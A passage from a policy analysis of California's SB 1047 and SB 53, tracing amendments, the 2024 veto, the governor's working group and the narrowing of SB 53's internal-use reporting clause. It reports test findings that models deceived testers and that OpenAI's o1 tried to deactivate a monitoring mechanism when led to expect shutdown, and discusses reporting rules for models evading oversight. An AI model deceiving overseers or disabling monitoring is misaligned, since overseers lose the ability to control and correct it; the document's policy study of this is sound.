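| Remove references to perjury | Adopted |
| Publish a redacted protocol instead of filing it with the Division | Adopted, with a copy for the attorney general |
| Count a fine-tuned model as new above $10 million or 10% of the original's cost, whichever is greater | A fixed threshold of $10 million |
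| Drop the rules on uniform pricing | Adopted |
| Drop identity checks on large customers of computing providers | Kept |
| Allow 15 days to report a safety incident | Kept at 72 hours |

The amendments eliminated the Division, which addressed the fear of a new agency with wide and unpredictable powers. Its most important work would move to the existing Government Operations Agency, which would update the computing thresholds, issue voluntary safety guidance and write binding rules for auditors. A Board of Frontier Models, enlarged from five members to nine, would have to approve the guidance and regulations. The amendments also gave the public more information by requiring developers to publish their protocols and audit reports, with redactions, instead of sending them to the Division.

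The amendments removed the penalty of perjury, so opponents could no longer say that the bill would send anyone to prison. Developers would instead submit ordinary "statements of compliance" to the attorney general.

The fine-tuning threshold was a concession to start-ups and open-source developers. Anyone who spent less than $10 million on computing power to fine-tune a covered model would have no duties as a developer, and no agency could lower that figure. The exemption also covered private work, although Calvin presented it as protection for open source. A company could download a powerful model, spend $9 million adapting it and use the result in-house without having to test it or write a protocol.

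Another amendment limited a developer's liability for misuse to harms it had caused or "materially enabled", so the developer would not be liable if a criminal could have built an equally dangerous model without its help. This answered part of Lofgren's objection about downstream users, and again mostly concerned the release of models.

The change from "reasonable assurance" to "reasonable care" affected training more directly. The old standard effectively required a developer to promise how a model would turn out, which it can hardly do before training. Reasonable care requires a developer to do what a sensible developer would do with the information it has. Calvin explained that models can behave unexpectedly and that developers cannot foresee every harm.

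The new standard was therefore a fair answer to the objection about prediction, but it reduced what the bill added to existing law, which already requires reasonable care. The bill's main contribution would now be to specify what evidence of care a court should consider, including the quality of the protocol and how well the developer had investigated the risks.

### The duties left before training

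Wiener kept four duties that applied before and during training, according to the *SB 1047 Section-By-Section Summary*, although opponents had urged him to wait until release. The developer had to protect the model against theft and misuse, be able to shut it down, write and follow a safety protocol under named senior staff, and publish that protocol.

The amendments, however, made the duties much harder to enforce. Under the June text, the attorney general could have sought a fine as soon as a company started training a covered model without writing a protocol. Under the amended bill, the company would pay no fine unless the violation caused harm or created an imminent threat to public safety. Wiener conceded more here than Anthropic had requested, because Anthropic would still have let the state act against a developer that had no protocol.

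The attorney general could still ask a court for an injunction, an order to do or stop something. In a letter to Newsom on 21 August, Anthropic (2024) described this power as broad and worried that the state could use it before any harm had occurred. Calvin thought injunctions would be hard to get, because California courts grant them only against wrongful acts that threaten irreparable injury. If Calvin was right, a missing protocol alone might not justify one. The attorney general would also have to know that training had begun, and none of the pre-training duties required the company to announce it.

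The protocol still had to describe how the developer would test the model, including the possibility that someone might modify it to be more dangerous. But the developer could now choose its specific tests after training had started. Of the amendments, this one most directly addressed Anthropic's complaint about long training runs. It also meant that a company could look at early results and then choose tests it expected the model to pass.

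Calvin wrote that developers would record the tests before "deployment". In the summary, "deployment" means "using or releasing" a model, so the change did not postpone testing until a public launch. A company would still have had to assess a model and take reasonable care to put safeguards in place before its employees used it in their ordinary work. It could not have used the model if an unreasonable risk of critical harm remained.

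The June text had also required an auditor's certificate before a model could be used, but under the amended bill developers would need only an auditor's report on their compliance. An audit could expose poor precautions, but a company's own staff could start working with a model without an auditor's approval.

The exception for testing, which was in the bill by 22 August, was probably added that month. In its July letter, Anthropic had asked for the removal of a possible "catch-22", in which the text might have forbidden outside experts to test a model until someone had tested it. The exception solves that problem, so Anthropic would have had less reason to complain if the July text had already contained it. Calvin did not list the exception among the amendments.

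He also did not list the change that extended the ban on risky use to ordinary in-house work, although this was the bill's strongest restriction on in-house activity. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic objected to it in their letters of 21 August. If the wording first appeared on 22 August, neither company had seen it, so their silence is only weak evidence that they could have accepted it.

### Who changed position

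Anthropic changed its position the most. In July it had promised to support the bill only if Wiener accepted every amendment. By 21 August it considered the bill "halfway" between its own proposal and the original, and told Newsom that the benefits "likely outweigh its costs", though it said it was not certain of this and did not ask him to sign. It thought the compliance burden was manageable, and it particularly valued the requirement that developers be honest about their protocols, since nothing then stopped a company from misleading the public about its safety tests.

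Anthropic still had doubts about the attorney general's injunctions and about how the new agency powers and compulsory audits would work together. It also blamed some of the opposition on the bill's supporters, saying they had paid too little attention to unnecessary burdens until very late. It thought prescriptive rules might make sense later, once the industry had established better practices, perhaps in as little as two or three years (2026 or 2027).

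Some of the bill's critics in Congress softened slightly. On 15 August they wrote to Newsom with serious concerns about the bill and, according to OpenAI, urged him to veto it if it passed in its current form. Four days later, House Science Committee Democrats (2024) acknowledged that the amendments had added flexibility and clarity, but still saw "substantial problems with the underlying construct of the bill".

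OpenAI wrote its letter of opposition after the committee had adopted the amendments. Further changes by Wiener would probably not have won the company over, because it objected to states regulating frontier models at all. The California Chamber of Commerce (CalChamber) also remained opposed, although the Assembly had removed the exemption that CalChamber called a catch-22. After the veto, CalChamber (2024) said that the bill would have stifled innovation and asked that future rules conform to national standards.

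ITPro reported that the concessions also upset some industry experts, who objected that technology companies had shaped the amendments and thought the changes had weakened the bill. The Assembly still passed the amended bill later in August by 49 votes to 15, according to the Office of Senator Scott Wiener's *Senator Wiener’s Landmark AI Bill Passes Assembly*.

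## The final text of SB 1047, the veto and the governor's working group

The Assembly passed the amended SB 1047 on 28 August 2024, and the Senate accepted the Assembly's changes the next day. The votes were 48 to 16 in the Assembly and 30 to 9 in the Senate, according to a note by Bustamante for the European Audiovisual Observatory. Wiener's office announced an Assembly vote of 49 to 15, while the Los Angeles Times, in *AI safety bill passes California Legislature* (2024), reported 41 to 9. The newspaper probably had an early tally, since 41 was exactly the majority the bill needed and Assembly members can add their votes after a roll call if this doesn't change the result.

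The Senate's 30 votes were more than the 27 needed to override a veto. The Assembly's 48 fell six short of the required 54, with 16 members not voting.

### Duties before training and before use

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), the enrolled text that both houses passed and sent to the governor, imposed duties at two points. The first was "before beginning to initially train a covered model". The second was before the developer used the model for any purpose "not exclusively related to the training or reasonable evaluation" of it or to legal compliance, or made it available for "commercial or public, or foreseeably public, use".

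Before training, the developer had to meet the four duties that Wiener had kept in August: security, "the capability to promptly enact a full shutdown", a written safety protocol and its publication. The protocol had to state its requirements clearly enough for an outsider to "readily ascertain" whether the developer had met them. It still had to cover the risk that someone could use the model to create another dangerous model. The developer also had an open-ended duty to take reasonable care to implement any other appropriate measures against unreasonable risks.

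The bill required the developer to send the published protocol to the attorney general, who could request the unredacted version. The state would therefore have received the protocol before a company's first covered training run, but would not have been told when training started.

When a customer rented enough computing power to train a covered model, SB 1047 would also have required the provider to assess whether the customer intended to train one, keep records for seven years and give them to the attorney general on request. A developer that trained in its own data centre would have had no outside provider keeping such records.

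At the second moment, the developer had to do four things:

- assess whether the model was "reasonably capable of causing or materially enabling a critical harm";
- record its tests and results in enough detail for outsiders to repeat them;
- take reasonable care to put safeguards in place;
- take reasonable care to make the model's actions traceable to it.

If an unreasonable risk of critical harm remained, the developer could neither use the model in its ordinary work nor release it.

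Under the bill, a company planning to let its programmers use a new model would have had to meet the same four requirements as a company planning to sell one. The safeguards could have differed, because a model that is safe when used by vetted employees may not be safe when used by millions of strangers.

### A company that uses its model only to write code

Suppose a company spends $200 million on computing power to train a covered model. It never offers the model to outsiders, but its engineers use the model to write the company's software. Under the enrolled text, the company would have had the following duties.

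| When | What the company had to do |
|---|---|
| Before training | Set up security, a shutdown capability and a protocol; publish the protocol with redactions and send it to the attorney general |
| During training and testing | Follow the protocol; the assessment duty does not yet apply |
| Before engineers start using the model for ordinary coding | Assess the risk of critical harm, record the tests, add safeguards and make the model's actions traceable; do not use it if an unreasonable risk remains |
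| Within 30 days of first using it this way | Send the attorney general a statement of compliance signed by the chief technology officer or someone more senior |
| Within 72 hours of learning of a safety incident | Report it to the attorney general |
| Every year | Review the protocol and safeguards; from 2026, hire an outside auditor and publish a redacted audit report |

The 30-day statement was probably the most important of these for in-house use. It had to describe the critical harms the model might cause, the risk that the protocol would fail to prevent them and how the officer had checked compliance. Kwon and Casper complain that outsiders get no signal when internal deployment begins. The attorney general would have learned of it from this statement, though up to a month late.

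A company that never released its model might have had to send only one such statement. The bill required annual statements only while a model remained in, or available for, "commercial or public use", which it still did not define. Because the bill treated a developer's own use separately from making a model available for commercial use, the company could argue that its in-house work did not count. The record-keeping rule had a similar gap. It required the company to keep its full protocol for as long as the model was available to others, plus five years, but an unreleased model would never be available to others.

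The exception covered only training and evaluation "of the covered model". Engineers could therefore arguably have used the model to improve the software for its own further training without assessing it first, but they would have had to assess it before using it to help build the next model. That distinction would have been hard to enforce in a company where the same engineers do both with the same software.

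The attorney general's options depended mainly on whether harm had occurred. If the company had started training without a protocol and no harm followed, the attorney general could have asked a court to declare the company in violation of the law or order it to comply, but could not have sought a fine.

If poor security had let someone steal the weights, the attorney general could probably have sought a fine, because the bill allowed one for a violation that caused "theft or misappropriation of property". The maximum was 10% of the cost of the computing power ($20 million here) for a first violation and 30% ($60 million) for a later one. If the model had broken into a hospital's network while it was supposed to be writing code, the attorney general could also have sought damages. In either case the state would have had to prove a violation, and most of the duties required only reasonable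 care, so a careful company might have paid nothing even after a serious accident.

To help the attorney general learn of problems, the bill said developers could not stop employees from reporting violations to the state or punish them for doing so. The protection extended to contractors and unpaid safety advisers. It also covered reports that an AI model posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, even if the model was too small to count as a covered model and the employer had broken no law.

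### The reasons Newsom gave for the veto

Newsom (2024) vetoed the bill on 29 September. In his message to the Senate, he wrote that California was home to 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies. He described other AI bills the legislature had sent him that year as responses to "current, rapidly evolving risks" such as deepfakes, threats to privacy and workforce disruption.

The governor first objected that SB 1047 selected models by their size. He asked whether regulation should depend on the cost and amount of computing needed to develop a model or on "the system's actual risks". Smaller, specialised models might be "equally or even more dangerous", so a law covering only the largest could give the public "a false sense of security".

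He was right about whom the bill covered. The $100 million cost test would have excluded a model trained on biological data for $5 million, however dangerous it was. After the veto, as Bommasani and colleagues pointed out, the Chinese company DeepSeek showed that developers could reach a given level of performance with less computing power, which made size a poorer guide to capability.

But this argument supports covering more models as much as it supports vetoing the bill. Newsom did not propose covering more models, and in the same passage he worried about curtailing innovation, which a wider law might do even more.

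The objection also affects when duties can apply, which Newsom did not discuss. No one can test a model for its actual risks before it is trained. Bommasani and colleagues later called the point at which a quantity first becomes measurable its "determination time", and warned that a law can hardly require action before then. If the law covered only models that tests had shown to be dangerous, a developer could not know before training whether it had any duties. Newsom's preferred approach would therefore have made pre-training duties very difficult to write, although he never said he was against them.

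He also objected that the bill took no account of whether a system was "deployed in high-risk environments", made critical decisions or used sensitive data. In his view, it applied strict standards "to even the most basic functions" if a large system performed them. Many rules for technology do depend on how it is used, because software that controls a power station needs more scrutiny than software that suggests recipes.

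This approach suits AI systems built for one job better than it suits general-purpose models. A model that suggests recipes may also be able to explain how to attack a power station. SB 1047 addressed what a model could do, and marketing a model for a harmless use does not remove its dangerous abilities.

The approach also barely covers in-house use. The coding model in the example does not run in a hospital, court or power station, make decisions about anyone's job or loan, or need to handle personal data. Newsom's three criteria would hardly justify strict rules for it, even though it may have access to the training systems, the safety tests and its own weights. A lawmaker could fill this gap by classing an AI company's own computers as a high-risk environment. Nothing in the message suggests that Newsom had this in mind, and he wrote of threats "that could emerge from the deployment of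 AI".

His last main objection was that the bill was "not informed by an empirical trajectory analysis of AI systems and capabilities". He did not explain the phrase, which probably means a forecast based on measured progress. He pointed to the federal AI Safety Institute, which was writing guidance on national security risks, and to his own agencies' studies of threats to critical infrastructure. He still agreed with Wiener that "we cannot afford to wait for a major catastrophe".

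This standard is reasonable for public products, which researchers can buy and test. It is much harder to meet for in-house use, because almost all the evidence is inside the companies. A state that wants such evidence before it regulates must either rely on what companies volunteer or require them to disclose it. SB 1047's compliance statements and audit reports would have supplied some of it.

In his veto message, Newsom did not criticize the duties that applied before training, and he did not mention the shutdown capability, the audits or in-house use. He wrote that "safety protocols must be adopted" and that the state should implement proactive guardrails. He also rejected the argument that only the federal government should act, writing that a California-only approach "may well be warranted".

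In August, eight business and policy groups, including the Chamber of Progress and the Silicon Valley Leadership Group, urged Newsom to veto the bill because "it regulates model development instead of misuse". Their letter, NetChoice's *SB 1047 Joint Veto Letter to Newsom* (2024), called this the bill's fundamental problem, one that no amendment could cure. Newsom did not repeat the argument. That is weak evidence that he accepted rules on development, since a governor need not list every reason for a veto. But it makes it hard to claim that he vetoed SB 1047 because its duties began too early.

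### Lobbying and pressure from Congress

Newsom's stated reasons may not fully explain the veto. The best evidence for a more commercial motive is his remark on 17 September, at a conference held by the software company Salesforce, that he was concerned the bill could have a "chilling effect" on AI development. Bloomberg's *Newsom Says He's Concerned About 'Chilling Effect' of AI Bill* (2024) quoted him as adding, "We dominate this space, and I don't want to lose that." He did not hide this concern, and the veto message repeated it in more formal language.

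The industry had run what Brice (2024), in *California's governor vetoes controversial AI safety bill*, called an "intense lobbying campaign" against the bill. Lovely wrote that Andreessen Horowitz had hired one of Newsom's closest advisers as a lobbyist. After the veto, Marc Andreessen, the firm's co-founder, thanked Newsom for choosing "economic growth, and freedom to compute, over safetyism", according to Roll Call's *Members of Congress pushed back on California's AI bill* (2024). Fortune (2024) later described the firm's effort as a "winning crusade".

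This shows that opponents had access to the governor and liked the result, but not that they changed his mind. Supporters lobbied him too. More than 125 people from the entertainment industry signed a letter asking him to approve the bill, and Elon Musk backed it. A few weeks before the veto, Newsom told a reporter that with a bill like this "it depends on who the last person on the call was" and how persuasive that person was, according to the Los Angeles Times article *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley*. He may have been half joking, but the remark suggests that he was undecided at the time and that lobbying could have made a difference.

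Thad Kousser, a political scientist at the University of California, San Diego, gave the public broadcaster KQED a less conspiratorial explanation for the veto. He said few people in Sacramento could predict how the bill would affect the AI industry, and many in the industry were calling it dangerous. A veto may simply have seemed safer. Wiener told KQED that the governor's office had not engaged with his office while the bill was moving through the legislature. If so, he had little chance to learn which clauses Newsom would accept.

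Opposition from Newsom's own party in Congress was the other common explanation for the veto. Eight House Democrats from California, led by Zoe Lofgren, wrote to him on 15 August, before the legislature had passed the bill. They saw "unnecessary risks for California's economy with very little public safety benefit" and thought the bill prioritised extreme scenarios over present harms such as disinformation and non-consensual deepfakes. Government Technology called it unusual for members of Congress to intervene in state politics like this.

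Nancy Pelosi also opposed the bill in a statement, calling it "well-intentioned but ill-informed" and "more harmful than helpful", according to Silicon Republic's *Nancy Pelosi latest to oppose California AI safety bill* (2024). Politico suggested she had a personal motive, because Wiener might one day run against her daughter for Pelosi's seat in Congress. Pelosi told KQED that her opposition "has nothing to do with elections". There is no direct evidence of how much weight Newsom gave her view.

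There is some textual evidence of Lofgren's influence. On the day of the veto, she praised the decision and said that any framework for AI risk "should be based on empirical data and fit for purpose", in House Science Committee Democrats' *Ranking Member Lofgren Commends Governor Newsom for Veto* (2024). Newsom's demand for an empirical basis was very similar. She had made the same demand in her August letters, where she complained of a "lack of evidentiary basis". But Newsom disagreed with her view that the state should leave the matter to the federal government.

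Lofgren objected to parts of the bill, but in a 19 August letter to the Assembly speaker, she and her colleague Anna Eshoo supported its whistleblower protections and praised its new public reporting requirements, according to the House Science Committee Democrats. The experts Newsom consulted after the veto recommended versions of both.

Lobbying and party pressure probably help explain why Newsom vetoed the bill. They explain much less about in-house use, because the members of Congress focused on open models and on what "end users do with their products". Only the business groups' letter opposed regulating development itself.

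### The working group and "trust but verify"

On the day of the veto, Newsom announced that he had enlisted experts to help the state design workable rules. This effort became the Joint California Policy Working Group on AI Frontier Models, led by Fei-Fei Li, who had opposed SB 1047; Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, president of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace; and Jennifer Tour Chayes, a dean at the University of California, Berkeley. The group published a draft in March 2025, received more than 60 responses and issued its final report on 17 June. Bommasani and colleagues, who wrote the report, took no position on any particular bill, but Wiener drew on their work for SB 53.

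Newsom's working group accepted his demand for evidence but interpreted it broadly, to include historical comparisons, simulations and sound reasoning about what might happen, as well as harm that had already occurred. It observed that nobody has to watch a nuclear weapon explode to know that one could do great damage. On this view, the absence of an AI catastrophe was no reason to delay.

They also thought the evidence had become stronger since the veto. AI companies' own reports showed their models getting better at biology and hacking. OpenAI's o3 model, released in 2025, had outperformed 94% of expert virologists on a test. In other experiments, models had deceived their testers or tried to disable oversight.

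Their general approach was "trust but verify", meaning that a government should use what AI companies know about their own systems, but outsiders should be able to check it. They drew this lesson partly from the tobacco and oil industries. ExxonMobil's scientists, for example, predicted global warming with 63% to 83% accuracy while the company told the public that the science was uncertain. The authors were concerned that an AI company may also know about a danger long before anyone else does, though they did not accuse AI companies of similar deceit. This concern applies especially to a model that only the company's own staff can use.

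Based on this approach, the report gave advice on disclosure, outside testing and incident reports. On disclosure, it said the industry was too secretive about five subjects: training data, safety practices, security, testing before deployment and the effects of models on society. It cited the 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index, which scored developers by how much they disclosed. The average score was 47% for information about risks, 31% for measures to reduce them and 15% for effects on society.

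Two of the five subjects directly concern what happens before release. The working group wanted companies to disclose how they protect "unreleased model weights" from outsiders and from their own employees. It also wanted to know how long external testers had with a model before deployment and whether the developer paid those testers. It did not ask companies to disclose how their staff used unreleased models.

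They generally preferred public disclosure, because journalists, academics and campaigners often notice harm before the government does. They accepted that companies could give some sensitive commercial information to the government alone, provided the government kept it secure.

The working group favored third-party assessment, arguing that thousands of outside researchers would find problems that a company's own testers miss, and would be more independent. It saw legal risk as the main obstacle, because many companies' terms of service forbid safety research, and researchers risk losing their accounts or being sued. It suggested a "safe harbor", a legal protection for people who test models in good faith.

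This advice works for models the public can already use. The paper noted that most major models were available in some form and that the remaining question was whether researchers had permission to test them. Researchers have no access to an in-house model, and a safe harbor does not give them any. The annual audits in SB 1047 would have covered such a model, because the developer would have had to let an auditor see its unredacted records.

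The working group suggested that lawmakers consider protecting whistleblowers who report dangerous conduct that breaks no law, such as ignoring a company's safety policy. SB 1047 had included such a protection. The suggestion may be the most valuable part of the group's advice for in-house use, since employees are often the only witnesses.

The California Report on Frontier AI Policy also recommended a system for reporting harmful incidents, modelled on those for aircraft and medicines. Reporting would be mandatory for developers and voluntary for users. The report advised the state to begin with a narrow list of harms so that important reports did not get lost among trivial ones. It warned that people often fail to report even when the law requires it.

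This system is designed to monitor models "post-deployment", meaning after people have started to use them. SB 1047's 72-hour rule had no such limit and would have covered a theft of weights or a model acting on its own inside the company. The paper also raises the possibility of excusing developers from mandatory reports if they tested a model sufficiently before selling it and published a summary. That could reward careful companies, but they would not have to report problems the tests had missed.

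### What the working group wrote about internal use

The working group's report mentions internal use in three places. Its review of current risks repeats a finding from an international scientific report that there is "significant uncertainty" about how developers' internal use of AI could affect the pace of further AI development. This is the closest the working group's report comes to discussing automated AI research, and it offers no view of its own.

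The most substantial passage comes at the end of their discussion of the energy industry. They described tests in which models behaved deceptively. In one, OpenAI's o1 tried to deactivate a monitoring mechanism 5% of the time when it was led to believe it would be shut down. The authors doubted that any of these cases posed an immediate danger, but they thought the results raised questions about keeping control of AI systems during training and during "deployment inside frontier AI companies". They called oversight "critical" for companies' internal testing and safety controls. They wrote that "policies that govern internal deployment are common for high-risk emerging technologies" and gave the example of biosecurity, where laboratories must follow strict rules for research whether or not they release anything.

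The comparison is a good answer to Andreessen Horowitz's claim that regulation normally begins when a product reaches consumers, but it is less helpful as a guide to drafting. Nobody can yet list dangerous AI models before they exist, the way regulators can list dangerous viruses before a laboratory starts work on them.

The working group did not turn the passage into a recommendation, and none of its eight key principles mentions internal use. It did not propose a duty before training or say whether companies should assess a model before staff begin to use it. It argued that early decisions are hard to reverse, and cited the Morris worm of 1988, which spread out of its author's control and compromised 5% to 10% of the machines on the internet within a day. Researchers had warned about the weaknesses years earlier. This argument supports acting early, but it does not establish when a developer's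 duties should start.

The working group's advice on thresholds could have excluded models used only in-house. The group advised against using training compute alone, which it thought worked best as a first filter. It saw more promise in thresholds based on risk tests or on a model's effects in the wider economy. A threshold based on the number of customers would miss a model that has none, however heavily its developer relied on it.

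The third reference is in the list of changes made after the March draft. The list includes a revision to the chapter on historical lessons to emphasise "evidence-generating policy that accounts for internal AI deployments". It includes no similar change to the chapters on transparency and incident reporting, which contained most of the report's practical advice to legislators.

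## How the internal-use clause of SB 53 was written and narrowed in 2025

Wiener's next bill, SB 53, was already moving through the legislature when the working group finished its report. In the first half of 2025, the bill covered whistleblower protections at AI companies and plans for CalCompute, a public computing cluster for academics and start-ups. Two Senate policy committees each approved it 13 to 0, and the full Senate passed it unanimously on 28 May, according to the Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 53* (2025). The Assembly later added the duties to publish safety plans and report risks, so none of these votes shows support for rules on in-house use.

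The early bill could have helped outsiders learn what companies do with unreleased models only if an employee noticed a danger and decided to report it. The July amendments put a duty on the company itself.

### The clause of 8 July

The Assembly's version of 8 July appeared three weeks after the working group's final report. It required a large developer to write, implement and publish a "safety and security protocol". According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's summary, the protocol had to describe in specific detail how the developer would test for catastrophic risks from internal use of its models, including the risk that a model would get round the company's oversight. It also had to include a schedule, "specified in days", for reporting the results. The developer had to publish any assessment of these risks on its website according to that schedule.

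A company that wrote "90 days" in its protocol would have had to publish about four times a year. The bill set no maximum interval, so a company could have chosen a year or longer. The bill required assessments only indirectly, by making developers implement a protocol that had to describe tests for internal-use risks. A company with a vague protocol might have had little to publish.

A public schedule would have made the duty fairly easy to check. Anyone could have checked the developer's website on the due date to see whether a report was missing, and researchers could have compared different companies' tests. The developer could redact trade secrets, cybersecurity details and information that would endanger public safety or national security, but it had to describe what kind of information it had removed and why, and keep the full text for five years.

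The committee thought this clause particularly important because the most serious risks "may emerge well before deployment", and the bill's other reports covered only models that a company was releasing. Publication would let decision-makers, experts and the public prepare. In support, the committee quoted the working group's remarks on internal deployment, though the group had not made a recommendation based on them.

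The clause therefore went further than the report on which Wiener had based the bill. One of the sponsors, the Secure AI Project, however, wrote in a letter that the committee printed that the required protections for internal use and cybersecurity "directly mirror recommendations in the Report". This overstated the match on internal use but was fair for cybersecurity, since the working group had asked companies to disclose how they protect unreleased weights.

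### What the committee added on 16 July

At the committee's hearing on 16 July, Wiener agreed to amendments, most of which made the bill stricter. The committee passed the bill 10 to 0.

One amendment would have required developers to tell the state about some dangerous models before releasing them, even if nothing had gone wrong. The 8 July text listed four kinds of "critical safety incident" that a developer had to report to the attorney general within 15 days. The committee added a fifth, which occurred when a model first reached one of the danger thresholds that the developer had set in its own protocol. A model can cross such a threshold during training or while only employees are using it, and the clause made no exception for either case.

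The committee took the idea from thresholds that companies already used. Google had reported that Gemini 2.5 Pro had passed an early-warning threshold for cyberattacks, and OpenAI had written that its models were "on the cusp" of being able to help novices create known biological threats. Both statements appeared in documents that companies publish about the models they release, so a company that kept such a model in-house would have had no occasion to publish such a document.

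The committee also extended the internal-use clause to assessments of "dangerous capabilities", which included the ability to evade the developer's control. Under that wording, a developer could not have withheld an assessment by arguing that a dangerous capability was unlikely to lead to a catastrophe.

From 2030, an independent auditor would have had to check every year whether the developer had followed its protocol and whether the protocol was clear enough to determine that. The auditor would have had access to everything the developer produced under the law, including the unredacted internal-use assessments. The committee compared relying on companies' own assessments to letting students grade their own exams. It delayed the audits because the AI auditing industry was still young.

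The committee was more cautious about requiring developers to be able to shut models down. SB 1047 would have required this, but the July amendment to SB 53 required developers only to disclose whether they could promptly shut down the copies they controlled.

### From public assessments to confidential summaries

The 5 September version of the bill rewrote the internal-use clause. The table compares the July text, including the committee's amendments, with the law Newsom signed, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025).

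| | July text | Enacted text |
|---|---|---|
| What the developer reports | Any assessment of catastrophic risk or dangerous capabilities resulting from internal use | A summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk resulting from internal use |
| Who receives it | The public, on the developer's website | OES, in confidence |
| When | On a schedule in days that the developer sets in its published protocol | Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that the developer sets and gives to OES in writing |
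| Redactions | Allowed on listed grounds; the developer explains them and keeps the full text for five years | No rule for the summaries |
| Which models | The developer's foundation models, except any its protocol excludes as posing no material catastrophic risk | Models trained with more than 10^26 operations |
| What the published plan covers | Tests for internal-use risks, in specific detail, including models that circumvent oversight | The developer's approach to the same risks, and how it reviews safeguards when deciding on extensive internal use |

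Besides the assessments, the public lost the ability to know when each report was due, which the July text would have provided. Under the enacted law, a developer that departs from the three-month schedule notifies only OES, so the public cannot tell whether a summary is late.

The law also doesn't define "summary", so developers can decide what to omit. They must explain redactions and keep the full text only for documents they publish. The information-sharing clause lets OES and the attorney general send incident reports and whistleblowers' reports to the legislature, the governor and the federal government, but it doesn't mention internal-use summaries. OES must also report to the legislature each year, but only on incidents. Legislators could therefore struggle to judge whether the internal-use clause is working.

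The September text was stricter in a few respects. It set a default interval of three months, where the July clause had none, and required any alternative to be reasonable. It also required developers to review safeguards when deciding to use a model "extensively internally", whereas the July text did not mention the decision to begin in-house use. This requirement is much weaker than SB 1047's ban on risky in-house use, because the developer only has to describe its own review process and follow it.

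The September version also required an incident report to state whether the incident was connected with internal use, and it added "comply with" to the duty to write and implement the safety plan, now called a frontier AI framework. The changes kept internal use in the bill and dealt with it more explicitly in some places, but removed the risk assessments from public view.

### The official reason for secrecy

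Under California's constitution, a law that limits public access to official documents must include an explanation of the interest it protects. In July, the bill's explanation covered incident reports, employees' reports and summaries of audits. The enacted version replaced the audit summaries with assessments of internal-use risk. The stated reason for limiting access is that these documents may contain information that "could threaten public safety or compromise the response to an incident".

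The concern about incident response hardly applies to an assessment written before any incident. The concern about public safety is more plausible, since an assessment might describe a weakness in the company's security or a way for a model to avoid monitoring. But the July text already let developers remove such details before publication, so the stated reason better supports withholding parts of an assessment than withholding all of it.

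The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection changed its description of the bill accordingly in a second analysis, for a hearing on 11 September. In July it had written that the bill created a "holistic transparency framework" covering the period from initial training to after deployment. In September it dropped "holistic" and claimed only that the bill would provide "some insight and scrutiny". It repeated that the most serious risks may emerge before deployment but left out the earlier sentence about helping experts and the public to prepare.

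The September version also moved incident reports from the attorney general to OES. Neither analysis explains why, but one possible reason is that OES already housed the California Cybersecurity Integration Center, which coordinates the state government's cybersecurity work. The cost estimates do not seem to reflect this change. The Office of Senate Floor Analyses still expected the Department of Justice to spend about $2 million a year on eight staff to review incident reports and enforce the law. It gave no figure for OES, which would now receive the reports and have to protect the summaries.

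Groups had little time to object to the new text. It went into print on a Friday, and the committee heard it the following Thursday. The committee warned that some groups might not have had time to update their positions. The Assembly passed the bill on 12 September by 45 votes to 7, and Newsom signed it on 29 September, exactly a year after he vetoed SB 1047.

### Other changes that affect in-house activity

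Several amendments that don't mention internal use also changed what the state could learn about unreleased models, or which people the law protected when they reported on those models.

| Provision | July, after the committee's amendments | As enacted |
|---|---|---|
| Independent audits | Every year from 2030 | None |
| Revenue that makes a developer "large" | Over $100 million | Over $500 million, counting affiliates |
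| Unauthorised access to, or theft of, model weights | Always reportable | Reportable only if death or bodily injury results |
| Loss of control of a model | Reportable if it causes death, injury or property damage | Reportable only if it causes death or bodily injury |
| A model deceiving its developer to escape monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this | Reportable | Reportable only if it also demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk |
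| A model first reaching a danger threshold | Reportable | Not reportable |
| Protected whistleblowers | Employees and corporate officers, plus contractors and advisers who work on catastrophic risk | Employees responsible for dealing with the risk of critical safety incidents |
| Highest penalty | $10 million, for a repeated violation that was knowing and dangerous | $1 million per violation |

The change to the reporting rule for stolen weights matters most for unreleased models. The July text would have required a developer to report a theft within 15 days of discovering it, when the authorities might still have been able to trace the files. Under the enacted law, the developer does not have to report the theft until someone has been hurt, and by then the thief may have made many copies.

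The whistleblower chapter kept a broader definition, which also includes thefts that cause loss of property. An employee whose job is to guard against such thefts can therefore qualify for protection even though the company does not have to report them.

In other respects the whistleblower provisions became much narrower. The July version would have protected every employee, including an engineer who noticed something alarming while using an unreleased model to write code. The enacted version protects that engineer only if their job includes managing the risk of critical safety incidents. Other employees can still rely on California's general whistleblower law, but it protects reports of illegal conduct, and having a dangerous in-house model may not be illegal.

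The committee pointed out that the amendments also removed protection for outside testers and auditors. The July text had barred developers from using contracts to stop firms that assess catastrophic risk from going to the attorney general. These testers are among the few outsiders who see a model before release.

Raising the revenue threshold exempted some companies from the internal-use rules. Under the July text, a developer with $300 million in revenue would have had to publish its assessments. Under the enacted law, it does not have to send the state summaries of them. When it releases a model, it must still publish basic facts such as the release date and intended uses.

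The cut in the maximum penalty had a mixed effect on in-house use. The July amendments had based penalties on whether the developer knew it was breaking the law and how much danger it created. A developer that broke the law unknowingly and endangered nobody faced a penalty of at most $10,000, which it could avoid for a first violation by correcting it within 30 days. A knowing violation that created no danger could cost up to $100,000. Only a knowing violation that created a serious danger could cost $1 million, or $10 million if repeated.

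The enacted law replaced this scale with a single cap of $1 million per violation, and the fine depends on severity. The maximum fine for deliberately failing to report on internal use, when this endangers nobody, is now ten times what it was in July. The maximum fell for companies that repeatedly and knowingly put people in danger. For them the new cap is low, at less than 0.2% of annual revenue for even the smallest company that counts as large.

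Some changes widened the bill. The 8 July version defined a risk as catastrophic if it could kill or seriously injure more than 100 people. The committee lowered this threshold to 50, and the enacted law kept it there. But the July definition covered harm from a "single incident, scheme, or course of conduct", while the enacted one covers only harm from a single incident. A risk of three linked attacks, each killing 40 people, would have met the July definition but does not meet the enacted one.

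The definition also became narrower for cyberattacks. In July it covered models that could "conduct or assist in" a cyberattack. As enacted, it covers attacks that a model carries out without meaningful human oversight. It may not cover an employee who uses an in-house model for a cyberattack and directs each step.

SB 53 also kept the committee's method of counting computing power. Developers must add up the operations used in the original training run and in any later fine-tuning or other substantial modification. A company that keeps improving an in-house model can therefore cross the threshold of 10^26 operations without starting a new one.

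### What the trade associations argued

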